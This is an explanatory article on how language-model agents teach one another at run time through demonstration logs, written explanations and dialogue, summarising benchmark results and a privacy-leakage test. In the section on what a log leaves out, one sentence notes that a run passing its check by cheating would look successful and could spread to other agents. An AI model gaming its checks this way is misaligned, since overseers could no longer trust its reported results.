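# How language-model agents pass knowledge to one another through demonstration and dialogue

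## What it means for one agent to teach another at run time

One language-model agent (the teacher) can teach another (the student) at run time, when both are in use and their training is over, by producing text for it to read. The text may be a record of the teacher at work, an explanation, or an answer to a question. Reading it changes how the student acts without retraining, and the change lasts only while the text remains in the student's context.

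### Models, context and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of one) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The likelihoods depend on the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, which developers set by training. Most training happens in pretraining, when developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the weights until it predicts the text well. This gives the model broad knowledge, including grammar, chess openings and the usual ways to fix broken software. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, however many questions the model answers.

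The context, which is the text the model can read while it answers, does vary. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines it as "the set of tokens included when sampling from a large-language model". OpenAI's definition also includes the model's own output. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) quotes both. Context has a maximum length, and a new session normally starts without the text of the previous one. Once a book is no longer in the context, the model has only its weights to go on, and reading the book did not change them.

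An agent is a language model that acts in steps and sees the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a broader definition, which covers any AI that plans, handles tasks of several steps and interacts with its surroundings with little or no human oversight. In the systems at issue here, the surrounding software, often called the harness, puts the task into the context, and the model writes an action: a command, a web search, a message. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next one. After $t$ steps the agent has a history

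$$h_t = (q, o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $q$ is the task, each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is an observation, meaning whatever came back from the environment. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns this history into probabilities for the next action: $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The notation comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*.

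Teaching at run time is possible because of in-context learning, in which text in a model's context changes its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. In the standard example, the context contains a few film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a review without a label, and the model supplies the missing label.

### What passes from teacher to student

Luo and colleagues give an example of what an agent can have to pass on. A coding agent has to make a program work with a new release of a library. It runs the tests, traces the failure to a function that the new release has removed, and substitutes the apparent replacement everywhere. The target test now passes, but the full set of tests reveals a fault elsewhere. The agent undoes the change and writes a small wrapper that supports the new function and preserves the old behaviour. It then reruns the full set, and every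 test passes.

Now a second agent gets a similar job in a different program. The first agent's patch is useless there because the files and the failing function are different, but the second agent can still follow the first one's procedure, which is to reproduce the failure first, keep the edit local, run the full test suite as well as the narrow test, and roll back if something else breaks.

The second agent could get that procedure from a demonstration (the log of the first agent's actions and observations), an explanation, a dialogue in which it asks questions, or a handover note the first agent left. It could also get it from a peer, an agent that works alongside it but isn't assigned to teach it, or at the end of a relay, in which each agent rewrites or passes on what the previous one sent.

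Whatever the route, the arithmetic is the same. Call the transmitted text $m$. Without teaching, the student acts according to $\pi_S(\cdot \mid h_t)$. With teaching, it acts according to

$$a_t \sim \pi_S(\cdot \mid m, h_t).$$

The policy $\pi_S$ is the same in both cases, with the same weights and the same tools, and only the text to the right of the bar has changed. So everything the teacher contributes has to be in $m$. If the teacher has a habit that appears in neither its log nor its explanation, the student can't learn it from the teacher. A false $m$ enters the formula in the same way as a true one, so the student has to judge whether the text is reliable from the text itself, from what it already knows and from what happens when it acts.

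*Social learning* (Mohtashami and Hartmann, 2024) applies an idea from human psychology to language models. The psychologists Bandura and Walters described how people learn from others, rather than from their own trials, through verbal instruction or by imitating a live example. In the language-model version, the teacher writes either an instruction for the task or a set of new examples. In the paper's illustration, a teacher model runs on a device where people have marked incoming messages as spam or not spam. The messages are private, so the teacher can't forward them and instead makes up new ones that illustrate the same distinction.

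"Teacher" and "student" are roles, not kinds of model. In the chess experiments in *D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026), Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 is the student of a stronger model in one pairing and the teacher of a weaker one in another. A teacher need not be the more capable model, since it may just have read a manual that the student hasn't.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and retrieval

The older way to give a model a new skill is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through more training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. When the training signal comes from another, usually stronger model, the process is called knowledge distillation, and developers adjust the student's weights until its outputs resemble the teacher's. Yuan and colleagues note that this requires access to the student's weights, which rules out many commercial models, as well as computing power and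 enough training data for the student to generalise. Afterwards the knowledge is somewhere in the weights, where it is hard to inspect or correct. A page of text avoids these problems, but it takes up room in the context every time the student needs it, and the student loses the lesson when the text is removed.

A lesson given as text at run time can also be trained into a model. *Position* (2025), a paper on agents' long-term memory, describes context distillation, in which developers train a model to behave without a text as it would with it. In the version that Snell and colleagues proposed in 2022, teacher and student are the same model, but the student gets less text. Once the training has worked, the model no longer needs the text, so this is no longer teaching at run time, even though the content of the lesson hasn't changed.

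The term "distillation" can be misleading here. Yuan and colleagues use it for a method that teaches through text and leaves the weights unchanged. Luo and colleagues define "agent distillation" as requiring that the teacher's knowledge stay available to the student in later episodes, after access to the teacher has ended. The knowledge may persist as weights, stored documents or changes to the harness. They explicitly exclude in-context learning and consultation between agents when the effect ends with the episode, but these cases are the core of run-time teaching.

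Retrieval from a shared store is also related to run-time teaching, but it has no teacher. Many agents can write to and read from one pool of memories. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) mentions AgentKB, a system that keeps a single pool for several kinds of task. As in run-time teaching, the agent's weights stay fixed and whatever it looks up enters its context. However, a search procedure picks the passages, and their author may have had no particular reader or task in mind. If the student then does badly, the fault may lie with the search rather than with the lesson or the student's reading of it. In run-time teaching, the text passes from one agent to another without a search.

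A written note that one agent leaves for another is a border case. A note that stays available for later tasks counts as distillation under Luo and colleagues' persistence test, because it outlives the episode that produced it. It also looks like a very small store. But a particular agent wrote it for a successor, it has an effect only while it is in the successor's context, and it does not change the successor's weights. By those criteria it belongs with teaching, as do skill files, which are written procedures that an agent loads when a task needs them. The boundary is a matter of convention, and most people would call a searchable folder of ten thousand such notes a database.

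### Measuring a lesson

The simplest measure is the transfer gain: the student's score with the transmitted text minus its score without it. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average score of a policy over a set of tasks, and $\pi_S^m$ for the student with text $m$ in its context. Then

$$\text{transfer gain} = J(\pi_S^m) - J(\pi_S).$$

A gain of 15 points means one thing if the teacher is 20 points ahead and another if it is 60 points ahead. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide by the distance between teacher and student:

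$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{J(\pi_S^m) - J(\pi_S)}{J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_S)}.$$

Suppose the student solves 40% of the tasks alone and 55% with the teacher's text, while the teacher solves 70%. The transfer gain is 55 − 40 = 15 points. The original gap between student and teacher was 70 − 40 = 30 points, so the text closed half of it.

The share is negative if the text makes the student worse, and it exceeds 1 if the student overtakes the teacher. It is unreliable when the two start close together. With a student at 40% and a teacher at 42%, a one-point change in the student's score due to luck changes the share by 0.5. The share also depends on which teacher the experimenters chose. Yuan and colleagues gave the teachers a ready-made written procedure for two of their three kinds of task, to create a gap worth measuring. That is legitimate, but it means that a share of 80% in one experiment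 and 60% in another can't be ranked without the raw scores.

Before the ratio was applied to agents, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) used it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they called it "performance gap recovered". They studied fine-tuned models in a reversed arrangement, with a weak model supervising a strong one. The bottom of their scale is the weak teacher's own score, and the top is the score the strong student reaches after training on correct answers. The formula has the same form, but its end points differ, so figures from the two kinds of study aren't directly comparable.

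Either measure needs a fair baseline. The student without the text should have the same tasks, tools and number of steps. Even then, some of the gain may not come from the lesson's content, since almost any paragraph about checking one's work might make an agent more careful. A stricter comparison would give the untaught student an unrelated text of similar length.

### New knowledge or a reminder

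Even when a gain is well measured, the student may have been reminded of something rather than taught it. In the debugging example, any current model has seen advice like "run the full tests" many times in pretraining. If the student does better after reading the procedure, the text may only have reminded it, at a useful moment, of what was already in its weights. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the program repaired, but it is a serious problem for anyone asking whether knowledge can pass from one agent to another, because a reminder can work even if the teacher knows nothing that the student doesn't.

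Research on in-context learning ran into this early. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) argued that a model may ignore the task its examples define and fall back on what it brings from pretraining. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two possibilities. In task recognition, the examples only show the model which familiar task it faces. Its answer would be the same if it saw the inputs $x_i$ and the labels $y_i$ as two separate lists, with no indication of which label belongs to which input:

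$$p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

Task learning depends on how inputs are paired with labels, because the model has to learn a new rule from those pairs. Pan and colleagues isolated task recognition by giving the examples random labels, so the pairing carried no information. They isolated task learning by replacing the labels "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary symbols, reassigned for every prompt, and removing all wording that hinted at the task. They found that both processes occur.

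The same ambiguity arises when an agent gets better at a familiar task with practice, because nobody can tell whether it found a new rule or recovered an old one. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) starts from this problem and uses 20 text games whose hidden rules are either novel or contrary to common sense. In one game, working hard doesn't earn the player a promotion, but stealing a colleague's lunch helps. Pretraining hurts the agent here, because what the model has read about offices suggests the wrong actions. At each step, the agent reads a description of the situation and a list of permitted actions, chooses an action, and sees what happens. The agent plays each game for five rounds, or ten in the harder games, and the game computes a score at the end of each round. The agent may carry its experience forward as text, but its weights do not change.

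Ten of the games also change their surface details between rounds but keep the same rule. In one, the player chooses dishes for a king with fixed tastes, and the menu changes each round. An agent that has noted "the first dish worked" can't rely on that in the next round, but one that has worked out which flavours the king refuses can use that knowledge on any menu.

Agents in Learn2Play Bench learn from their own trials, without a teacher, but the same design can also be used to study teaching. If a student that has never played the office game goes straight for the lunch after reading another agent's message, the message is by far the most likely source of that knowledge. Changing the menu would then show whether the teacher passed on the rule or only a single lucky move.

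Unfamiliar material can also come from written texts instead of games. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write texts that a model must learn from to solve the attached tasks. The experts invented things (the legal system of a fictional country, a new programming language), altered real ones (historical events, scientific definitions), or used specialist and very recent documents that pretraining was unlikely to have covered well. Studies of teaching by dialogue have used invented taxonomies of alien species for the same reason. When Dou and colleagues removed the text, the model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. A student that starts that close to zero has almost no prior knowledge for the text to remind it of, so practically its whole score with the text is transfer gain.

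What a model learns at run time can never be fully separated from what it learned in pretraining. A fictional legal system still has courts and precedents, and a model trained on a lot of law will learn it faster. Pan and colleagues concede that a large model may similarly be mapping the pattern in their arbitrary symbols back onto a concept from pretraining, in which case the apparent learning would be an advanced kind of recognition. Testing the student with the text removed doesn't rule this out, but it does show that the student could not have done the task from its weights alone, which is what matters most in an experiment on teaching.

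## Learning by watching another agent's demonstrations

To make a demonstration, a teacher does a task while its harness logs every observation and every action. A person or a program decides how much of the log to keep, and that part goes into the student's context ahead of the student's own task. The transmitted text $m$ then consists of one or more of the teacher's histories,

$$d = (q', o'_0, a'_0, o'_1, \ldots, a'_{n-1}, o'_n),$$

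where the primes mark the teacher's task, and the student chooses its next action from $\pi_S(\cdot \mid d_1, \ldots, d_k, h_t)$. Researchers call the case without demonstrations, $k = 0$, zero-shot.

The student can rarely just repeat the logged actions, because details such as the order number or the cup's position on the table change. It has to infer the rule behind the actions, but the log alone doesn't show which features of the situation mattered to the teacher.

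### One log, several rules

Suppose an agent that handles returns for an online shop leaves this log:

```
Task: the customer wants to return order 1182
get_order(1182)           -> kettle, 38 euros, paid by card, delivered 9 days ago
send_label(1182)          -> label sent
refund(1182, to="card")   -> done
```

A student reads it and then gets a return request for some other order. The log fits at least four rules:

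- Refund every order to a card.
- Refund to whatever the customer paid with.
- Refund to whatever the customer paid with if delivery was under 14 days ago, and otherwise give store credit.
- Refund without asking a manager, provided the item cost less than 50 euros.

In a second demonstration, the customer paid for a 20-euro lamp with a gift card ten days ago, and the agent refunds the gift card. This eliminates "refund every order to a card", but it provides no evidence about the 14-day limit or the manager, because this purchase was also recent and cheap.

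In general, if $R$ is the set of rules the student might consider, the rules that survive a set of demonstrations $D$ are

$$R(D) = \{\, r \in R : r(h) = a \ \text{for every step } (h, a) \text{ in } D \,\}.$$

Another demonstration eliminates a possible rule only if it contains a situation in which that rule would have led to a different action. Ten more logs of cheap kettles, paid for by card and delivered last week, would eliminate nothing. To reveal the deadline by example, the teacher has to include a late return, which requires guessing what the student might get wrong. A sentence in the log would also reveal it, such as "Delivered 9 days ago, so the customer gets the money back; after 14 days we only give store credit." Many agents write a short thought before each action, and a log that keeps those thoughts may contain such a sentence.

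The formula is an idealisation, because real teachers make mistakes and a language model doesn't work through a list of candidate rules. When several rules fit, the model's choice depends largely on pretraining. Most shops refund the original method of payment, so a model would probably guess that rule. The same guess would be wrong in a shop with an unusual policy, and the student couldn't tell from the log.

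An instruction and a demonstration can each be unclear alone but clear together. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person shows a robot a path through a scene that may contain a table, a laptop and a human, and adds an instruction as short as "stay away". A language model compares the path with the shortest possible one to infer which object the person meant. For example, if the path makes a wide detour around the laptop, the person probably meant "stay away from the laptop".

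Headings in a demonstration can supply some of the intent that a list of actions leaves out. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, demonstrations for 85 tasks in Google Slides. One format was a flat list of clicks and keystrokes, and another grouped the same steps under named subgoals such as "Open text box tool". On 43 tasks with vague descriptions ("make this slide look more professional"), the model passed 33 without a demonstration, 37 with the flat list and 39 with the grouped one. One task was to add contact details to a slide that had no field for body text. This required opening the menu search and picking the text-box tool, which took four keystrokes. In the flat list these looked like four unrelated steps, and the model sometimes got them wrong.

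Xing and colleagues recommend grouping, although it beat the flat list by only two tasks out of 43. Their control is more informative because it suggests that demonstrations make little difference when the instructions already specify the procedure. On 42 tasks with precise descriptions, the model's pass rate was between 86% and 88% in every format, including with no demonstration.

### Up to 512 demonstrations

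If one demonstration leaves several rules open, an obvious remedy is to show more. In *LMAct*, a benchmark that first appeared in December 2024, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2025) showed models up to 512 complete episodes, in contexts of up to a million tokens. The six tasks were tic-tac-toe against a random player, chess against the weakest setting of the Stockfish program, small crosswords, walking to a target on a grid, the Atari shooting game Phoenix, and making a simulated cheetah run. The demonstrations came from experts, mostly programs that play optimally or close to it. The prompt left out the rules, so a model had to infer its task from the demonstrations, though any of these models would have recognised a chess game. Each test episode started from a position that the demonstrations didn't contain.

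Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations they gave to seven models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In most cases, the number of demonstrations hardly affected the score. The models lost nearly all their chess games, with or without examples. But o1-mini and o1-preview improved steadily at tic-tac-toe and matched the expert at 256 demonstrations, and the Gemini models improved at the grid task when the prompt gave positions as coordinates.

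In other cases, more demonstrations made the student worse. When the grid was drawn in text characters, most models did worse as examples were added. On the cheetah task, one or two demonstrations helped almost every model, but further ones lowered the score. Ruoss and colleagues call this "in-context interference". The models chose worse legal moves but did not make more illegal ones, and the cause remained unclear.

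In a control experiment, the experimenters put a single episode in the context and tested the model on the same episode, so it could succeed by copying. Every model except o1-mini did well. These models could therefore find an action in the context and reproduce it, but they often failed to apply it to a new position. The experiment didn't show whether demonstrations are a poor way to convey such tasks or whether the models made poor use of long contexts.

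The first explanation seems likely, at least for chess. The expert was Stockfish at full strength, which finds its moves by searching through many continuations, and the log contains none of that search. A student that sees only the moves would have to reconstruct the reasons for them, and a few hundred games is very little data for that.

### Software without a manual

A software interface suits demonstration better, because much of what the student needs is visible in the function calls. In *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025) studied agents that have to use an API (a set of functions that one program offers to others) without its documentation. The teacher agents had the documentation. Each demonstration consisted of a task, the steps so far and one function call, taken from a successful run.

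The experiment compared three ways of passing these calls on to a student: the raw demonstrations, a document that a language model had written from them, and that document with the example calls attached. For reference, some students got the original documentation. The tasks came from three datasets: WorkBench (office work such as email and calendars), τ-Bench (customer service for a shop) and CRMArena (customer records). Of the five models in the study, Mixtral and Gemma only wrote documents. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the other three solved with five demonstrations per function.

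| Dataset | Student | Raw demonstrations | Generated document | Document with calls | Original documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | o3-mini | 41.5 | 28.9 | 32.6 | 24.2 |
| WorkBench | GPT-4o-mini | 50.7 | 32.4 | 40.4 | 17.2 |
| WorkBench | GPT-4o | 17.8 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| τ-Bench | o3-mini | 48.5 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 78.6 |
| τ-Bench | GPT-4o-mini | 42.1 | 35.3 | 56.6 | 69.1 |
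| τ-Bench | GPT-4o | 54.6 | 27.7 | 58.2 | 86.3 |
| CRMArena | o3-mini | 69.2 | 52.3 | 60.5 | 72.1 |
| CRMArena | GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 29.3 |
| CRMArena | GPT-4o | 66.3 | 8.2 | 54.1 | 84.5 |

Raw demonstrations beat the generated document in all nine rows, and attaching the calls to the document improved it in all nine, so the calls contained useful information that the model had left out of the document. The original documentation beat raw demonstrations on τ-Bench and CRMArena. On WorkBench it did worse than raw demonstrations for all three students (though only by half a point for GPT-4o), which is odd if demonstrations are only a substitute for a manual. Patel and colleagues suspect that raw demonstrations had an unfair advantage, because the tasks in each dataset follow a few repeated patterns and a logged call can be close to the answer to a test task.

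More demonstrations didn't help here either. On WorkBench, increasing the number of raw demonstrations per function from 5 to 35 lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 50.7% to 40.1%, and the other two students' scores also fell slightly. On the other two datasets, the longer prompts soon exceeded the models' maximum context, so the resulting scores of zero don't measure how well the models learned.

### Whole runs or single steps

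Since context is limited, it matters how much of a log the student gets. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, compared entire runs, which they call trajectories, with short excerpts. Their test was AppWorld, where an agent sends email, makes payments and shops through 457 functions in nine simulated apps. GPT-4o solved the following shares of the 168 standard test tasks:

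| Demonstrations in context | Tasks solved (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 21.9 |
| One handwritten trajectory, the same for every task | 50.6 | 14.6 |
| One random trajectory by an agent | 58.9 | 14.8 |
| One trajectory from a similar task | 64.0 | 13.4 |
| Two trajectories chosen as a set | 65.8 | 11.5 |

The selection program chooses the two trajectories as a set, so it tries to find a pair that together covers what the new task needs. The two trajectories most similar to the task may both show the same thing.

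One similar trajectory gives a transfer gain of 28.9 points and a random one gives 23.8, so most of the benefit has little to do with the particular task. Presumably the student learns how AppWorld works in general, such as how to look up a function or find the user's details, which it can learn from almost any successful run.

The teacher in this experiment was GPT-4o, the same model as the student. Gupta and colleagues had it attempt the training tasks repeatedly, with its earlier successes as demonstrations, and kept only the runs that passed the benchmark's automatic checks. Its only advantages over the student were extra attempts and a reliable way to tell which had worked. The logs also helped a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, whose solve rate was 14.3 points higher with two selected trajectories plus excerpts than with the handwritten trajectory.

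Trajectories are expensive because the model rereads them at every step. Each additional one makes the model process about 100,000 more tokens per task, and using two instead of one raised the cost by 40%. The step-level alternative is much cheaper. After each step, a program searches the logs for thoughts similar to the one the student has just written. It then adds the matching step and the one after it to the end of the context, where they stay for a single decision.

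These excerpts generally helped, but less than whole trajectories did. A student that already had two well-chosen trajectories solved 65.8% of the tasks with or without the excerpts. On a harder set of tasks, which involved apps that no demonstration covered, its score was 38.7% without them and 38.2% with them. Excerpts may help less than whole trajectories because they show what to do next but not where the run is heading.

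### What has changed with newer models

The student models discussed so far date from 2024 and early 2025. Much of the recent work uses GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It can control a robot by looking at camera images and choosing where each gripper should go next. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Without any demonstration, Astra ranked above all 40 specially trained robot policies on the public leaderboard.

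Zhang and colleagues then gave Astra a demonstration of the same task with the objects arranged differently, and compared results across 340 pairs of task and layout. Astra succeeded in 22.9% of episodes without a demonstration, 17.9% with one made of images and gripper positions, and 12.9% with one in text, so the transfer gain was negative in both formats. On tasks where Astra had failed every time without a demonstration, it succeeded in 2 of 150 episodes with images and in none with text. The decline came from tasks it could already do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may be limited by precision rather than understanding, or that it may reuse positions from the demonstration even though its own layout is different, but they tested neither explanation.

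Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran a later experiment on the same benchmark in *JustRUA*. They first improved the harness so that Astra kept all its earlier images and each motion stopped early so that it could look again. They also told the model to follow a demonstration's order and geometry without copying its coordinates. With these changes, demonstrations mostly stopped doing damage, but they did not clearly help. The benchmark score was 38.0 without a demonstration, 39.9 with sixteen still images from a successful run, and 35.2 with a text version of the same run. The images did change the model's behavior. Over 42 episodes, it passed objects from one arm to the other by way of the table 15 times with the images and 9 times without them, and it dropped 20 objects instead of 26. These improvements rarely decided whether a task succeeded, because something else usually went wrong.

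*VICTR* (2026) reports a similar result with ten demonstrations per task, which helped Astra less than they helped π0.5, a smaller model trained for robots. The paper's explanation is that Astra can already work out from the instruction and the scene what an unfamiliar task requires. It adds that a record of Astra's own attempts, marked as successes or failures, might be more useful.

Some recent results are positive. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports gains from a few demonstrations on web tasks, the board game Othello and the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require finding a hidden rule. Demonstrations can also target a known weakness. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) added short clips of the moments when a motion needs correcting, and both Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 improved. Astra stacked cups in 10 of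 10 trials, up from 8 of 10, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

Too many examples can still do harm. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), the first good worked examples raised a model's score, but adding more eventually pushed it below the score with no examples. The paper attributes the drop to the length of the context and distraction from the question. It covers single questions rather than agents, but the curve resembles the one for the cheetah task in *LMAct*.

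The biggest change is in how much the student can do unaided. The models of 2024 often couldn't play simple games even with hundreds of examples. Astra performs fairly well from the instruction alone, so a demonstration can add less, at least in robot tasks where the remaining difficulty is physical. None of these experiments repeats the *LMAct* tasks, so it is not yet known whether a current model could make better use of 512 episodes.

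### One demonstration and a rehearsal

A demonstration can be much more valuable if the student gets to try out what it has inferred. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, combined one demonstration per task with practice in a simulator, and left the model's weights unchanged. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model studies the demonstration and writes a memory file that covers the objects' roles, the order of the stages, and how to grasp and place things. A filter rejects coordinates, so the file can say "grasp the handle at its midpoint" but can't give a position on the table.
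2. The model practises on the demonstrated scene and revises the file until it succeeds repeatedly.
3. It rehearses on new scenes. After a failure it drafts a revision, which enters the file only if it makes that scene succeed.
4. The file is then final, and the model works from it in scenes it has never seen.

With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, this system succeeded in 83.4% of episodes across the 50 tasks of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark. The best trained policy, which learned from 50 demonstrations per task, succeeded in 61.7%. On plain scenes, the system scored 83.6% and the trained policy 81.5%. When textures, lighting, table heights and clutter were randomized, the trained policy fell to 41.8%, while the system with its memory file still scored 83.2%.

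To find out where the gains came from, Fang and colleagues removed parts of the procedure on ten of the tasks. With only the instruction, the model succeeded in 68.0% of episodes. Showing it the demonstration during the task gave 67.5%, and having it turn the demonstration into a memory file without practising gave 69.0%. The demonstration alone therefore made almost no difference, which agrees with the RoboDojo results. Adding practice raised success to 78.5%.

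Practice without a demonstration was worse than no practice at all. In a separate comparison, in which the model learned every task afresh, the full procedure reached 86.0%, and rehearsal from the instruction alone reached 56.5%. Two of the ten tasks never came right within the allotted practice and scored zero. (The version without a demonstration also lost a final check that compares the finished scene with the demonstrated one, so not all of the difference is due to learning.)

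This fits the shop example. A demonstration narrows down the possible rules, and rehearsal then puts the student in situations where the remaining rules lead to different results, as the late return that the teacher forgot to include would have done. Without a demonstration, the student has too many possibilities to try. But rehearsal is learning from one's own trials, so only part of the 83.4% is social learning. Rehearsal also requires a simulator or some other setting where failure has few consequences.

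### What a log carries and what it leaves out

Demonstrations convey format well because they preserve details that nobody has recognised as important. In τ-Bench, an order number has to begin with "#", and without it the software returns only "Order not found", which doesn't reveal the real problem. A student that imitates a logged call copies the "#" without having to know that it matters. A written description includes such a detail only if its writer noticed it, and the generated documents never mentioned the "#". Patel and colleagues also had an agent practise and a model write guidelines from its experience, and in two trials the model recommended removing the "#". When the researchers added the correct rule by hand, success rose from 10% to 49%.

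Demonstrations also convey the order of steps well, even when nothing in the log labels the steps. In one RoboDojo task, the robot has to turn over a mahjong tile and add it to a row, which a single arm can't do. Astra passed the tile to the other arm only when given a demonstration. Even the text version was enough, although it recorded the handover only as coordinates, with the left gripper opening at a point where the right gripper later closed. But as Wang and colleagues put it, "The demonstration fixed the plan, and the episode then failed somewhere else." The demonstrating robot also gripped the tile upright before pushing it into place, and neither the images nor the coordinates gave the reason for the grip. Astra left out this step with both kinds of demonstration, knocked the row over and scored zero.

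Exceptions are harder to learn from demonstrations, because a log of what the teacher did contains little about what it could have done instead. For example, some WorkBench functions accept an earliest and a latest time, both optional. The more demonstrations the document-writing model saw, the more often it wrote that these parameters were required. Patel and colleagues think this was because the demonstrations used them repeatedly. If every call includes a parameter, the log doesn't show whether it is required or just usually included. Only a successful call without the parameter would show that it is optional.

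A student also can't tell from one log in which other situations the method will work. In the rehearsal experiment, the teacher's choice of arm suited the object's position in the demonstration. The model normally chose an arm for each scene, but when Fang and colleagues made it always use the teacher's arm, success in the randomised scenes dropped from 80% to 72%.

Demonstration logs also include the teacher's mistakes. Patel and colleagues counted every call in a successful run as expert, even when the agent first wrote to a non-existent email address and then looked up the right one. The WorkBench demonstrations left out the software's replies, which made the error even harder for the student to spot. A run that passed its check by cheating would also look like a success, so one agent's cheat could spread to its teammates.

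Recording the teacher's reasons as well as its actions might fix some of this. In *ICLR* (2026), a robot policy learned from demonstrations that included visual reasoning traces, and it outperformed policies that learned from actions alone on unseen simulated tasks. But its developers had trained it to use such traces, so a language model with fixed weights might benefit less.

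## Explanations a teacher writes for a student

An explanation can include a deadline or an exception that the teacher's logs happen not to show. When the teaching is one-way, the student can't ask about anything the explanation leaves out.

### Google's social-learning protocol

Mohtashami and Hartmann, whose work first appeared in December 2023, designed their protocol for private data, such as the spam messages on people's phones. Each of $N$ teachers has its own labelled examples of a task. The student has none, and the teachers may not send it theirs. Instead, each teacher writes a text, and an aggregator assembles these texts into one prompt $m$. The student then answers every new question $x$ by reading $m$ followed by $x$. The protocol doesn't allow dialogue. The teachers all get the same request and don't talk to each other, and the student can't ask what a vague sentence means.

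The experiments covered two kinds of text, synthetic examples and instructions. Each of eight teachers produced synthetic examples by putting some of its private examples into its own context and letting the model continue the list. The aggregator then picked from the results at random. A single teacher produced an instruction by reading eight private examples and describing their format and any patterns it saw. Its prompt included a warning that this description would be the only hint the student got.

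The teachers and the student were all copies of PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, so the teachers' only advantage was having the examples. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent. The column for private examples shows how accurate the student could have been if privacy were no concern.

| Task | No help | 8 private examples | 8 synthetic examples | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
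| Supply a passage's missing last word | 69.8 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 85.1 |
| Answer yes/no questions about a passage | 68.1 | 90.5 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Solve school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 64.1 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
| Detect spam, labels not listed | 14.2 | 96.0 | 86.5 | 92.9 |
| Detect spam, labels listed | 92.7 | 96.8 | 91.5 | 93.4 |
| Remove punctuation inserted into a word | 22.0 | 74.5 | 69.2 | 40.4 |

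Synthetic examples did about as well as private ones on the missing-word task and the maths problems. They did worse on the spam task, probably because the model mostly invents ordinary messages. When the prompt already listed the two labels, the student did slightly worse with synthetic examples than with no help.

The maths scores of zero were due to answer formatting. The scoring program accepts an answer only if it follows four hash signs, and the written instructions tended to omit this requirement. The generated software manuals also omitted the "#", but the synthetic examples included the hash signs.

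This also means that the 63-point transfer gain from synthetic maths examples is misleading. The untaught student scored 16.4% when the researchers gave it one sentence about the format. Much of the remaining gain probably came from seeing solutions written out step by step, which helps a model reason. Some of the synthetic solutions were wrong, but this did no visible harm.

A further experiment casts doubt on whether the teachers taught any maths. Mohtashami and Hartmann replaced them with a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, which solved only 17.7% of the problems even with 16 private examples in its context. The larger student solved 63.8% with 16 examples written by this weak teacher and 63.6% with 16 private ones. It looks as though the student could already do the maths and needed to see what kind of answer to give, which Pan and colleagues call task recognition. The punctuation task may have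 involved more learning, since the student scored 61.8% with the weak teacher's examples and 73.5% with private ones.

### How much private data leaks

The teachers almost never copied a private example word for word (in fewer than 0.1% of cases), but a synthetic example can still give away a name or a number. To measure this, Mohtashami and Hartmann adapted a test called Secret Sharer:

1. Plant a made-up secret, called a canary, among every teacher's private examples. One canary contained a sentence like "The secret code is 1234".
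2. Run the teaching process to get the prompt $m$.
3. Compute how likely the student's model finds the canary as a continuation of $m$, adjusted for length. Do the same for 999 similar secrets that no teacher saw.
4. Count how many of the 999 score higher than the canary. This count is the canary's rank.

If nothing leaks, the rank is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999 and averages about 500. If the prompt fully reveals the secret, the rank is 0. Over 100 runs each for codes and names on two of the tasks, the average rank was between 435 and 467, which suggests a small leak.

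The individual runs are less reassuring. The planted secret was the student's first choice out of a thousand (rank 0) in between 3 and 8 of every 100 runs, when by chance this should happen once in 1,000. (The paper's table gives the chance rate as once in 100, which contradicts its own formula.) An attacker would need a list of candidates to exploit this, and a secret that every teacher holds is more exposed than one person's message. Synthetic examples are still much safer than the originals. When the teachers shared their data directly, the student was far more confident in the planted secrets, according to a summary by Mohtashami and Hartmann.

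*Can LLMs get help from other LLMs without revealing private information?* (Hartmann, Tran and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up in which the student has the private data. The student, a model small enough for a phone, sent a single query to a much larger teacher model, which replied with eight worked examples. The most useful query was the student's own problem with the names and numbers replaced. On school maths, this query raised the student's score from 11.3% to 55.9% of the teacher's, and only 1.2% of the private details remained in the queries.

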